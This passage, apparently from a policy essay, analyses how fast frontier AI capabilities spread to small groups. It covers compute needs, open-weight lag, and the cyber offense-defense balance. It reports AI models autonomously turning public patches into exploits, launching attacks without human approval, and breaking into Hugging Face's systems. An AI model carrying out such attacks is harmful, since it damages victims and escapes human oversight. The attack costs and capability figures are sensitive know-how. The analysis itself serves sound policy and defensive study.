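| FlashAttention (2022) | Speeds up a central calculation | 6.2 × 10²⁰ | 2.5 | 11 hours |

The Transformer is the most important idea on the list, and a small group could repeat all of its published experiments in an afternoon. But Barnett notes that his totals leave out failed attempts and the later work of showing that a method still works in large models. He also had no access to the methods that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep secret.

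The experiments are getting bigger too. Among innovations whose experiments used a significant amount of compute, total compute grew 2.5-fold a year and the amount of hardware grew 2.1-fold. If these trends continue, the median innovation in 2028 will need about 1,000 H100s and 10²⁴ FLOP. Projected back from 2028, the hardware trend has the median passing 300 H100s some time in 2026. The same group would have to compute without interruption for four to nine months to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, so it could complete about one such project a year, with no computing time left for failed attempts.

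Inventing a method is also different from benefiting from it. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, examined an earlier estimate that language models became 22,000 times more compute-efficient between 2012 and 2023. To compare an old method with a new one, they define a function f(C):

new method with compute C ÷ f(C) = same performance as old method with compute C

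If f(C) is always 2, the new method halves everybody's bill. If f(C) grows with C, large developers save proportionally more than small ones.

Gundlach and colleagues tested common improvements on small Transformers, changing one component at a time. Most gave less than a twofold gain. Together, the changes they tested gave a 7.9-fold gain over the LSTM, the design that came before the Transformer, compared with the 21.7-fold gain predicted by multiplying the separate gains. The gains from nearly all the smaller changes stayed about the same as the models grew, but the advantage of switching from LSTM to Transformer rose from 7.9-fold at a modest level of performance to 29-fold at a higher one.

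They then extended the curves to the compute budgets of 2023. The Transformer was worth a factor of 352 there, and a better rule for dividing compute between model size and training data, known as Chinchilla scaling, was worth 3.7. All the improvements they could account for came to 3,360. Because the factors multiply, each one's share has to be measured in logarithms:

log(352 × 3.7) ÷ log(3,360) = 0.88

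Two innovations whose value depends on scale therefore account for 88% of the gain. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that better algorithms have helped developers with a lot of compute more than those with little. They are extrapolating far, since their largest model had 29 million parameters, less than a hundredth as many as the one Vergnes trained. DeepSeek's experience is consistent with their conclusion. The final training run of its V3 model took 2.8 million chip-hours, against 31 million for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, and Epoch AI notes that the innovations that helped DeepSeek most work best at scale. Even V3's final run would take about 13 months on 300 chips.

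The Transformer fits both sets of findings. Its inventors needed only a few chips to show that it worked, and the developers who later trained it on thousands of chips got most of the benefit. A small group that makes the next such discovery and publishes it may therefore help frontier developers more than itself. Some discoveries also require more compute than a small group has. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), also by Byrnes, points out that finding the mistake that Chinchilla scaling corrected took a series of very large training runs.

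These findings may partly reflect what developers were looking for. They had more compute every year, so they kept the methods that made good use of it. Barnett's list also includes only methods that ended up in large models. Researchers who were short of chips might have found different ones, and Barnett thinks a strict cap could push research towards methods that take less compute to develop and use. The past record is therefore weak evidence that no method needing little compute exists, though it shows that the industry hasn't found one while looking for methods that make good use of more compute.

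Byrnes draws nearly the opposite lesson from the work of Gundlach and colleagues. He estimates that improvements to the learning algorithm have made training less than ten times more efficient since 2018, leaving aside the Transformer, Chinchilla scaling, better data and engineering for particular hardware. He infers that researchers get close to the best version of a method soon after discovering it. If the same holds for a brain-like algorithm, the inefficient period that Greenblatt expects to be long would be short, and large developers would have less time to exploit their advantage. Byrnes calls this weak evidence and says he has no experience training language models.

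Byrnes tests his estimate on nanochat, a small model that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks. It costs $73 to train, while GPT-2 cost about $43,000. He attributes the 600-fold saving to cheaper hardware (6×), better learning algorithms (5×), engineering (2.5×) and better data (8×). These are rough guesses, but on his figures better data was the largest factor, and a small group can download a good public dataset as easily as anyone else.

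### AI agents in place of staff

AI agents can now do part of the work of inventing methods, as they did in Mirendil's one-researcher project. This seems to favour groups with few people. If Byrnes is right that 30 person-years of work could separate an impressive result from superintelligence, good agents might do that work for a team of three.

However, both the agents and the experiments they design need chips. Anthropic has about 2,000 employees and 1.2 million H100-equivalents, which is about 100 times the staff and 4,000 times the computing power of a group with 20 people and 300 chips. If agents made human researchers unnecessary, the difference in staff would stop mattering, but the larger difference in computing power would remain.

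Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, model this kind of research mathematically. They use elasticities: the elasticity of one quantity with respect to another is the percentage by which it changes when the other rises by 1%. Let A be algorithmic efficiency, C the capability of AI systems, and "pace" the rate at which researchers improve A. Progress speeds up by itself when

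(elasticity of pace to A) + (elasticity of pace to C) × (elasticity of C to A) > 1

The first term reflects whether past discoveries make new ones easier or harder to find. It is well below 1 in traditional industries because new ideas get harder to find. The product describes the loop in which better algorithms produce better AI, which then finds better algorithms. With the data available, Cunningham and colleagues calculate that the condition holds if each additional point of capability, for example on Epoch AI's index, makes AI research at least 15% more productive. They roughly estimate the gain at 9% for the period since coding agents appeared, and they see signs that it is rising.

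Their definition keeps staff and compute fixed, so in principle a group that could never buy another chip might still have a self-sustaining acceleration. In practice, if agents can do only some parts of research, the remaining human work would slow small and large groups alike. If progress depends on experiments, the limit is chips, and better agents won't do much for a group that lacks the compute to test their ideas. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* finds that scale dependence can support an argument either for or against a runaway acceleration in software, depending on other assumptions.

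The Riemann proof has made some people more confident that agents will take over AI research. Alexandr Wang, Meta's AI chief, expects models to be able to automate all of it, according to Hindustan Times' *Meta’s AI chief talks about superintelligence, even as Muse models trail rivals*. Yudkowsky argues that the methods behind the proof should work for anything a computer can test, including making better AI. But some tests cost far more than others. Checkers certified all 17 million lines of the proof within a day, whereas testing whether a new training method works in a large model requires training one.

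## How fast do capabilities reach developers with fewer resources?

The largest developers will probably reach most new capabilities first, but others will follow. How soon depends on whether a group trains an equally capable model itself, downloads one that somebody else trained, or pays to use one over the internet. At the usual rates of progress, a small group would wait years before it could afford the training, but comparable models have lately become available to download within months.

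### Why large investors come first

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, treat a model's performance as a function of the money invested in training it. Chips turn the money into operations, and algorithms turn the operations into performance:

performance = algorithms(chips(investment))

Chips get cheaper and algorithms get better, so the same investment produces more performance every year. Training a system to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test of recognising objects in photographs, cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

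This progress makes a given level of performance cheaper, so more developers can afford it (the access effect). It also lets a developer get a better model for the same money (the performance effect). An improvement that lets a small group train last year's best model also lets a large developer train a better one.

Pilz and colleagues illustrate this with a frontier company, a company with a moderate budget and an individual, whose budgets each stay the same from year to year. A given capability appears once a model reaches a fixed level of performance, which none of them can reach at first. As training gets cheaper, the frontier company reaches it first, then the company with the moderate budget, and eventually the individual. By then the frontier company has developed new capabilities that the other two lack.

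The argument also applies to dangerous capabilities, so large investors should usually reach those first. Before others catch up, the first developer can warn governments and help build defences, but only if it finds the danger in its own tests before its users do. Some specialised models are exceptions. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took about 10²⁰ FLOP to train, a fifteenth of what Vergnes used working alone. Pilz and colleagues note that similar tools could help someone develop a biological weapon.

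The leaders can also lose their advantage when a task has almost no room for improvement. Programs have read handwritten digits with more than 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so spending more barely improves them and other developers catch up.

The leaders' budgets have grown much faster than everyone else's, whereas the three-developer example holds them constant. Frontier companies also keep their best methods secret, so the methods spread only through leaks, independent discovery and people changing jobs. Both of these lengthen the lead. But developers can also use models that others have trained, which the example leaves out, and this makes the wait far shorter.

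### The wait for a group that trains its own model

Take a capability that first appears in a model trained with 10²⁷ FLOP, roughly the outside estimate for Mythos 5. A group with 300 chips needs four to nine months to perform 10²⁴ FLOP, a thousandth as much. The wait until that is enough depends on how quickly better algorithms reduce the compute needed:

years = log(compute needed now ÷ compute available) ÷ log(yearly reduction factor)

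If the requirement falls to a third each year, the group waits log(1,000) ÷ log(3) = 6.3 years. If it falls to a sixtieth each year, the wait is 1.7 years. The same formula gives the times for other developers:

| Compute the developer can afford | Requirement falls 3-fold a year | Requirement falls 60-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ FLOP (a well-funded company) | 2.1 years | 7 months |
| 10²⁴ FLOP (300 chips for less than a year) | 6.3 years | 1.7 years |
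| 1.5 × 10²¹ FLOP (Vergnes's run) | 12.2 years | 3.3 years |

The slower rate is close to the 2.8-fold yearly gain that *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) takes from earlier research on language models. The 60-fold rate is only an assumption, used to illustrate very fast progress. Magic's saving over DeepSeek V4 Pro was nearly 60-fold, but one company's saving on one occasion is not a yearly rate for the whole field.

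Comparing individual models can suggest even faster progress. In Epoch AI's data, Kimi K2.5 scores slightly higher than Grok 4 with about one eighty-sixth of the compute, and it came out about six months later. But Grok 4 is a poor baseline because GPT-5 also outscored it with far less compute, and Grok 4's compute figure is uncertain.

Cheaper chips shorten the wait too. If a dollar buys 1.4 times as much computing each year, as Gundlach and colleagues assume, a group with a fixed budget waits 4.8 years instead of 6.3. But frontier developers' training compute has been growing fivefold a year, and another 6.3 years of that growth would multiply it by about 25,000. The trend is unlikely to last that long, but even a few more years of it would put frontier developers far ahead of the model that the small group had matched.

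### Routes that skip most of the training

Paid access is the quickest way to get a capability, because customers can use a model as soon as its developer starts selling access, though the developer can still monitor them. A thief gets the model's weights, however much they cost to train, and avoids that monitoring. Pilz and colleagues think rival companies, states or major terrorist groups might try to steal weights. If the developer publishes the weights, anyone can get them.

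Distillation is training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. It still requires a training run, but it saves the follower some of the work of finding out what good answers look like. Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on the best outputs of Anthropic's Fable, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Several leading Chinese developers deny that their progress depends on distillation.

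If Moonshot did distil Fable, that might explain why K3 came close to the best American models on many general benchmarks but did much worse at hacking. British and American government institutes tested K3 on 41 security flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs a web page's code. K3 scored 32.2%, against 76.2% for the leading American models. The American models gained full control of the target in 20 of the 41 cases and K3 in none. The Decoder points out that Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so a set of answers collected from Claude would contain few examples of them.

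If this explanation is right, a company that guards a dangerous capability against misuse also slows its spread to rivals. But Moonshot may instead have put less work into hacking skills. In any case, the delay was short. By late August 2026, Z.ai had released GLM-5.3, an open-weight model that can build complete, working cyberattacks on its own. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) put the release about five months after Claude Mythos Preview, which they call the first model able to do this. They work for Anthropic, a competitor of Z.ai.

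### How far behind the best open-weight models are

Researchers usually measure how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones by taking the best open-weight model and finding when closed models reached the same level. Epoch AI did this for every day from January 1 to May 28, 2026, using its index of many benchmarks. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses a separate Epoch index of hacking skills. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), compares GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro with older closed models.

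Two other measurements cover more recent models. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) uses task lengths from the research group METR, which records how long people need for the tasks that a model completes half the time. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) uses the Progress Index from the testing company Artificial Analysis.

| What the test covers | Date of the comparison | Lag | Source |
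|---|---|---|---|
| Many general benchmarks | January–May 2026 | 4 months | Epoch AI |
| Hacking skills, combined index | October 2026 | 6–7 months | Barry |
| Short hacking tasks | Mid-2026 | 4–5 months | AISI |
| Simulated attacks on whole networks | Mid-2026 | Almost 7 months | AISI |
| Length of task completed | September 2026 | 4.4 months | Mozilla |
| Progress Index | December 3, 2026 | 93 days | Raschka |

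Lyptus Research got a similar result of 5.7 months for hacking skills, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*.

Some of the variation comes from how the lag is measured. Epoch's scores have a margin of error, so it treats an open model as level with a closed one unless the closed one is significantly better. If the open model has to score higher outright, the average lag rises from four months to six. For example, Kimi K2.6 came out in April 2026 and scored 151.6, while Gemini 3 Pro, released five months earlier, scored 153.5. On the scores alone, K2.6 was at least five months behind, but the margin of error on each score is larger than the difference between the two scores.

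The measured lag also depends on the date of the count, because it grows by a day every day until a better open model appears. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on November 4, and Raschka's figure for December 3 is higher for this reason.

Open models also seem to fall further behind on long tasks. In AISI's tests, GLM-5.2 matched closed models from four months earlier on short hacking tasks. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, it got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was also seven months older and had not been at the frontier for hacking. AISI has fewer tests of this kind and considers the result weaker evidence. It may have slightly underestimated both open models because it didn't tune its setup to them.

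Public benchmarks probably make open models look better than they are. Developers can train on the published questions or adjust a model until its scores on them go up. Across 17 benchmarks in 2026, open models were four to six months behind on the public ones and eight to ten months behind on those with private questions. Some of that difference may come from how the models were tested, since testers often run open models through outside hosting companies, whose versions can perform slightly worse than the originals.

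All these figures also leave out closed models that their developers haven't released or that lack enough public results, such as the internal version of Claude that helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis. The lag behind the best existing model is therefore longer than the table suggests, although nobody outside the companies knows by how much.

Even a short lag can mean a large difference in ability. In Mozilla's analysis, the length of task that closed models can complete doubles every 5.5 months, so a lag of 4.4 months means they can complete tasks 2^(4.4 ÷ 5.5) = 1.74 times as long as open models can. If the frontier advanced faster, the same lag would leave open models further behind in ability. Raschka puts Kimi K3.1 Pro three months behind. But it scores 47 on Artificial Analysis's main index, compared with 65 for Claude Fable 5.2, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions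 are under threat as models may fall behind*.

### Is the lag getting shorter?

Whether the lag is shrinking depends on the test. AISI measured a lag of six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025, so by its tests the lag has shrunk. But Epoch's average lag rose from three months (2023 to October 2025) to four months (early 2026).

In June 2026, Dborin's *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* drew a straight line through the lags on Artificial Analysis's main index and found it would reach zero on December 3. Dborin didn't take the date seriously, because the average lag across 18 separate benchmarks had stayed at just under five months. Raschka's article, published on December 3, gave a lag of 93 days on a related index.

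*Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) argues that one fixed set of tests is a poor guide to how open and closed models compare over a long period, because each benchmark is informative only for a particular era. Once both kinds of model can answer nearly every question on an old test, it no longer shows any difference between them.

The supply of good open models could also shrink. Most of the best ones are Chinese, and the US has tightened its rules on renting advanced chips to Chinese companies. Z.ai has reportedly delayed some releases as a result. Anthropic has also strengthened its defences against distillation. Tom's Hardware estimates that these measures could lengthen the lag to nine months. Developers can also stop publishing their models, as Alibaba did with its large Qwen 4 model, which it offers only as a paid service.

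Even if every Chinese developer stopped releasing open models, the lag would roughly double to six months rather than return to years, as long as Amazon or another American company kept publishing models as good as the best American ones now. Raschka puts the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, 177 days behind the closed frontier.

### From downloading a model to running it

A group that downloads a large model still needs hardware to run it. Ergo, for example, has 1.1 trillion parameters. Only 55 billion are active at a time, but normally all of them have to be in the chips' memory. At one byte per parameter, that takes 1.1 terabytes, or 14 H100s with 80 gigabytes each, plus some memory for the text the model is working on. Storing each parameter in half a byte would reduce this to seven chips, few enough for one eight-chip server, though the model may lose some accuracy.

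Few individuals own such a machine, but a small group with 300 chips could run about 18 copies of Ergo at one byte per parameter, with two eight-chip servers for each copy. Renting the two servers for one copy costs $36 an hour at $2.25 per chip-hour.

Smaller machines can only run smaller models, which are less capable. According to Mozilla, in September 2026 the best open model scored three points below the best closed model on Artificial Analysis's index. The best model that fits on a single server scored ten points below the best closed model, and the best that fits on a single graphics chip scored 23 points below it.

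Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an August 2025 estimate that models an individual can run on a consumer graphics card match the frontier within a year or less. The lag may be longer in late 2026. Qwen 3.8-27B, which many people can run on their own machines, scores 20 on the current version of Artificial Analysis's index, less than half of Kimi K3.1 Pro's score and less than a third of Fable 5.2's. Index points don't convert directly into months, and the index has recently changed, so these scores are a reason to doubt the 2025 estimate but not enough to replace it.

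People without suitable hardware can pay a hosting company to run an open model for them, though the company can see what they are doing. An attempt at AISI's simulated network attack uses up to 100 million tokens, which cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro at the developers' advertised prices. Mozilla finds that the lowest price for a model as good as GPT-4 fell about 60-fold in 45 months, or threefold a year. However, DeepSeek at least doubled its price for output in August 2026.

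Complexity is an obstacle too, along with money and hardware. In Mozilla's survey of 1,411 developers, 27% named infrastructure or computing costs as a challenge in using open models, 23% named the complexity of setting up and running them, and only 17% said the models weren't good enough. These developers build ordinary products, but someone with worse intentions would face the same practical problems.

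### Does the gap close in the long run?

Even if the lag stays at a few months, the leaders' advantage in ability could grow or shrink as everyone improves. The lag also doesn't cover developers who train their own models on a small budget. Gundlach and colleagues argue that even those developers will nearly catch up, because extra compute brings smaller and smaller gains.

Their measure of performance is loss, which is how badly a model predicts the next piece of text. Lower is better. They use a known relationship between loss and compute C, in FLOP:

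loss = 1,070 × C^−0.155 + 1.7

No amount of compute can remove the 1.7, because some of what people write is unpredictable. Ten times the training compute reduces the other term by only 30%.

Now suppose that two developers each start with $1,000, enough for 10²⁰ FLOP. Both benefit from chips that improve 1.4-fold a year and algorithms that improve 2.8-fold, so the same budget is worth 3.92 times as much compute every year. One of them, the "meek" developer, keeps spending $1,000. The frontier developer also increases its spending 3.57-fold a year, so its effective compute grows 14-fold. After t years the difference in loss is:

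gap = 1,070 × [(3.92^t × 10²⁰)^−0.155 − (14^t × 10²⁰)^−0.155]

| Years | Loss, $1,000 developer | Loss, frontier developer | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.55 | 2.55 | 0 |
| 3.3 | 2.12 | 1.92 | 0.20 |
| 10 | 1.80 | 1.71 | 0.09 |
| 20 | 1.71 | 1.70 | 0.01 |

At first the frontier developer pulls ahead because it spends more. Later it is so close to the floor that it has little left to gain, while the small developer is still improving. The gap is largest when

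t = ln(ln 14 ÷ ln 3.92) ÷ (0.155 × ln 3.57) = 3.3 years

The starting budget determines the calendar date of the peak, although it doesn't appear in this formula. A $1,000 training run was at the frontier in about 2017, which puts its peak around 2020. GPT-2 cost OpenAI tens of thousands of dollars in 2019, and Gundlach and colleagues put the peak for a budget of that size in the early to mid-2020s.

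Spending that starts at $1,000 and grows 3.57-fold a year reaches about $340 million after ten years, which is realistic, but $113 trillion after twenty, which is roughly the yearly output of the world economy. The later rows are therefore not a forecast. A limit on spending would not preserve the leaders' advantage, because a frontier developer that stops increasing its spending has an even smaller lead. The choice of exponent affects the timing more. With an exponent of 0.057, from an older study, instead of 0.155, the gap takes nine or ten years to peak.

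People who only want to run models could catch up sooner. Gundlach and colleagues assume that the cost of running a model of given ability falls ninefold a year, so a user paying a fixed price per token can run a much larger model each year. A model ten times larger corresponds to about a hundred times as much training compute, so the user would soon have access to the best model available. At Mozilla's slower rate, a threefold fall in price each year, this would take longer.

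The evidence from real models is mixed. Among models that cost between 50 cents and a dollar per million tokens, the best have moved closer to the overall leader on MMLU-Pro. But when Gundlach and colleagues instead compared models by number of parameters, a rough stand-in for training compute, the gap seemed constant or growing.

A more serious weakness is that the formula describes only how well a model imitates a fixed body of human text. Reinforcement learning can teach a model things that no person has written down, and this kind of learning may have no comparable floor. A tiny difference in loss can also hide an important ability. Very little internet text requires arithmetic, for example, so a model that can't add predicts most of it just as well as one that can.

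### The same skill measured in two ways

*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) is a follow-up whose authors include all three from the earlier paper. It shows that whether developers converge depends on the measure. It considers two developers whose effective compute grows exponentially, one faster than the other. A measure is "meek" if the difference between the two developers on it eventually shrinks to zero, and "mighty" if it doesn't.

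Any measure with an upper limit is meek, provided that more compute never lowers the score. For example, an exam score can't go above 100%, so the slower developer eventually gets almost as close to that limit as the faster one. Assuming reasonably regular growth, a measure without an upper limit is meek only if it grows more slowly than log(log C), where C is compute. When compute rises a thousandfold, from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP, log(log C) rises by only 3%. Many measures without a limit grow faster than this, so the leaders keep their advantage on them permanently.

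In chess, the benefit of more compute depends on the opponent. A program on a cheap phone can now beat the world champion, so a better program would not win a larger share of games against people. But a program with more compute may keep getting stronger against other programs for a long time.

Fogelson and colleagues do the same with METR's task lengths. They start both developers at the level of GPT-4 in March 2023. The frontier developer's task length, meaning the length of task it completes half the time, doubles every seven months. The developer with a fixed budget follows the same path at 55% of the speed. The chance of completing any particular task depends on how its length compares with the model's:

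odds of success = (model's task length ÷ length of this task)^0.86

With these numbers, the comparison looks like this:

| | Frontier developer | Fixed-budget developer | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success on one-hour tasks, late 2026 | 86.3% | 52.8% | 33.5 points |
| Success on one-hour tasks, early 2033 | 99.97% | 97.4% | 2.6 points |
| Task length, late 2026 | 8.5 hours | 1.1 hours | 7.4 hours |
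| Task length, early 2033 | 14,263 hours | 67 hours | About 14,200 hours |

By 2033 the fixed-budget developer's AI can do one-hour tasks almost as reliably as the leader's. The gap in the same skill is much larger when measured by the length of tasks each can do. The leader's AI has gone from tasks that take a person one working day to tasks that take seven working years, while the fixed-budget developer's AI still can't do tasks that take two working weeks.

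These are illustrations, not forecasts. Real progress has already been faster. Mozilla gives a task length of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. The calculation also assumes that everyone benefits equally from better chips and algorithms. If frontier companies keep more of their methods secret, small developers will take longer to catch up, even on the measures that converge. Fogelson and colleagues conclude that small developers would still catch up on those measures eventually, as long as some progress is shared.

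The right measure depends on the danger. If a model only has to be good enough to guide a beginner through a specific dangerous procedure, the success rate matters, and small developers will eventually build such a model. If the danger comes from outwitting defenders who also have AI, or from attacking more targets than anyone else can, the leading developers may keep their advantage indefinitely.

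## Can a model behind the frontier still cause a catastrophe?

A small group can download or pay to use a model only a few months behind the best one. Whether that model could cause a catastrophe depends on whether the danger comes from its absolute capability or from its capability relative to other models. On the first view, a model that can help a novice make a pathogen can still do so however good other models become. On the second, the people who defend power grids and software have better models than the attackers and can stop any attack made with a weaker one.

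These views have different implications as the frontier moves. If the danger depends on a model's absolute capability, the number of people who have a dangerous model can only grow. If it depends on capability relative to the frontier, a model that was dangerous two years ago should be nearly harmless by now. On this second view, faster progress at the frontier would also make small groups less dangerous, because a six-month lag would mean a bigger difference in ability, while a pause would make them more dangerous by letting them catch up.

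In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, leans towards the absolute view. She separates policies that target the frontier from those that target a fixed capability, such as the ability to help a novice hack the US power grid. The frontier always consists of a few expensive systems, but a fixed capability gets cheaper every year, so a government that wants to restrict it has to watch more and more people. She compares this to a world where a nuclear bomb needed less and less uranium, until inspectors had to watch anyone with a large plot of land because soil contains traces of it.

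Toner accepts that defenders can sometimes use a better model to stop a weaker one, but treats this as one part of a wider effort. Even on the absolute view, an old model stops being dangerous to the grid once the power company fixes the weakness it could exploit.

### How investment changes the balance

In 2019, Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe found that when attackers and defenders in cybersecurity both invest more, the extra investment tends to help attackers if both sides are spending little, and defenders if both are already spending a lot.

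As a simplified example, suppose a program has 1,000 flaws, and attackers and defenders search for them independently and equally well. Defenders fix every flaw they find, so attackers can use only the ones defenders miss.

| Share of flaws each side finds | Flaws attackers find | Flaws attackers can use |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100 | 90 |
| 50% | 500 | 250 |
| 90% | 900 | 90 |
| 99% | 990 | 10 |

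Better tools help attackers until each side finds half of the flaws, and help defenders after that. A head start helps defenders further. If there are 1,000 flaws and each side independently finds half, attackers are left with 250 usable flaws. If defenders instead find 90% with a better model, attackers are left with 50. In practice they would probably have even fewer, since a stronger model should find most of what a weaker one finds, but one flaw is sometimes enough for an attack.

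Other technologies don't follow this pattern. Pilz and colleagues note that Garfinkel and Dafoe found large differences between military technologies, and that missiles probably favour the attacker.

Even in cybersecurity, the result assumes that defenders invest. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) assumes this of many leading technology companies but not of organisations that trail behind them. An attacker who invests something has the advantage over a defender who invests nothing. A small hospital with old software may therefore face more danger every year even as a browser maker becomes safer.

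### The defenders' head start

Toner calls the time between a capability's first appearance at the frontier and its wide availability an "adaptation buffer". During this time, defenders know what attackers will soon be able to do. Governments could train the operators of critical infrastructure, pay for defensive tools built on the best models and plan how to recover from a large attack. Many of these measures don't involve AI. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) likewise argues that as development gets cheaper, governments can't rely only on controlling what AI systems can do, and should also reduce the harm the systems cause once they spread.

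Developers can lengthen the buffer by delaying open releases of new capabilities, or researchers can do so by forecasting a dangerous capability earlier, so that preparation starts sooner.

Anthropic's release of Claude Mythos Preview was a practical test of the idea. The company first gave the model only to selected defenders, who found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software, according to Fasano and colleagues. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, also used it. *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) credits Mozilla's success to stronger models and to better ways of directing them and filtering out their false reports. Mozilla had previously considered it unrealistic to eliminate every exploitable flaw, and had aimed to make attacks so expensive that only organisations with nearly unlimited budgets could afford them. It wrote in *The zero-days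 are numbered* that defenders now "finally have a chance to win, decisively".

The head start lasted about five months. Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.3 then succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts on a test of flaws in Chrome, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview (Kumari, 2026, *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*).

Toner warns that a buffer may be too short, or that infrastructure operators may find it too hard to change their systems. A new technique could also suddenly make models that are already public much better at hacking. In that case there would be no buffer, because nobody can recall the copies.

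### Slow patching

*AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) tested GLM-5.3 on Firefox in the autumn, after Mozilla's work with Mythos Preview. It studied the patch gap, the time between when a developer publishes a fix in its public code and when users receive it. During that time, anyone can read the fix and work out which flaw it repairs.

The Epoch AI researchers gave the model the browser version and the public code changes made since its release. The model had to build an attack that could read files on the computer of anyone who opened a certain web page. It succeeded against all six Firefox releases they tried, using about $1,000 of compute for each. Each attack took the model 12 to 48 hours, according to iXBT's *Открытая ИИ-модель GLM 5.3 научилась вскрывать браузер Firefox* (2026). A group renting 300 chips spends $1,000 on rent in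 about an hour and a half.

The six successes were not independent, because every attack also needed the same unpublished flaw, which the model rediscovered each time. Mozilla fixed the flaw on October 27 after Epoch AI reported it. A similar attempt on Chrome failed after the researchers had spent around $100,000, so the result depends heavily on the target. Still, Firefox is well defended and its makers had access to a better model, yet an open-weight model could attack its users for far less than a nearly unlimited budget.

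Because of the patch gap, defenders also can't rely entirely on having a better model. If they find 900 of the 1,000 flaws in the example above and publish the fixes, all 900 remain open on any computer without the update. The published fixes show attackers where the flaws are, which makes an attack easier for someone with a weaker model.

Many organisations leave computers unpatched for weeks. The Costa Rica News' *AI Cuts the Time to Detect and Exploit Digital Vulnerabilities* cites an industry report in which the median time to finish installing patches rose from 32 to 43 days. The time attackers took to exploit a vulnerability fell from 63 days in 2018 to seven in 2025. Frontier models can be much quicker. Help Net Security's *Mythos Preview can weaponize N-day vulnerabilities in hours* (2026) reports that in a June study by Anthropic, Mythos Preview produced its first working attack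 on a Firefox flaw within an hour of the patch, 18 days before the release that contained the fix. The same study put the cost of a working attack on Windows at roughly $2,000.

A lag of several months gives defenders time to find old flaws, but attackers can turn each newly published fix into an attack within hours or days, before everyone has installed it. Hindustan Times' *How AI turns a software update into a hacker's guidebook* describes a system, found by Google in November, that was already doing this to real websites. It compared software before and after each fix, wrote an attack and launched it without human approval. Some of its language models ran on the operator's own computers, where no AI company could have cut off access.

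### What an attack costs

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes tests in which AI models attacked Zero Energy, the simulated network of a company that does secret commercial research. Experts spent five months designing and securing the network and left no deliberate way in. Starting without a password, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra gained control of the research systems in all 12 of its completed runs. GPT-6 Astra did so in all 11 of its completed runs, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. The median run with GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

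The conditions favoured the attacker. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, and the network had automatic protection software but no person or AI watching it and responding. An error in the setup also let the models reach internal services that they should have had to break into first. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) says the result doesn't prove that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation, but that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*.

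Both models that succeeded were at the frontier, so the test doesn't show what a trailing model can do today. It shows roughly how little an attack may cost once trailing models reach that level. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves Britain's toughest cyber test* reports that AISI thinks this could happen in 2027. A million dollars would pay for nearly 6,000 runs at $168 each, so money would then hardly limit a small group, though the group would still have to turn stolen access into a catastrophe.

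A company could spend the same $168 on attacking its own network first, provided it has access to the model and staff who can fix what it finds. Defenders don't always have that access. After OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, Hugging Face's investigators had to analyse more than 17,000 log entries with worse tools than the attackers had. ORF Middle East's *The Hugging Face Hack* argues that defenders will face this disadvantage again as long as developers withhold the best models or offer them only to approved organisations. The relative view assumes that defenders have the better model, which may be true of Mozilla but not of most potential victims.

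The low price of an attack is also a poor guide to the damage it does. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) points out that the balance can refer to spending, difficulty or the extent of the harm, which are separate matters. According to the NCSC's account in IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears*, the real attacks that British organisations have reported since September used old weaknesses that ordinary criminals could already exploit. Only the speed, persistence and low cost of the attacks were new. Some of them took services offline or gave the intruders a foothold, but that is well short of killing 50 people or causing a billion dollars of damage.

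Much smaller models can also do harm, though the evidence concerns less serious crimes. For *Small models, big threats*, Prateek Puri of the research institute RAND downloaded benchmark scores for more than 5,000 open-weight models. He found that the model size needed to average 35% on six general tests had fallen about tenfold in a year. The scores cover skills such as mathematics and following instructions, though writers sometimes cite the study as if Puri had tested the models for dangerous abilities.

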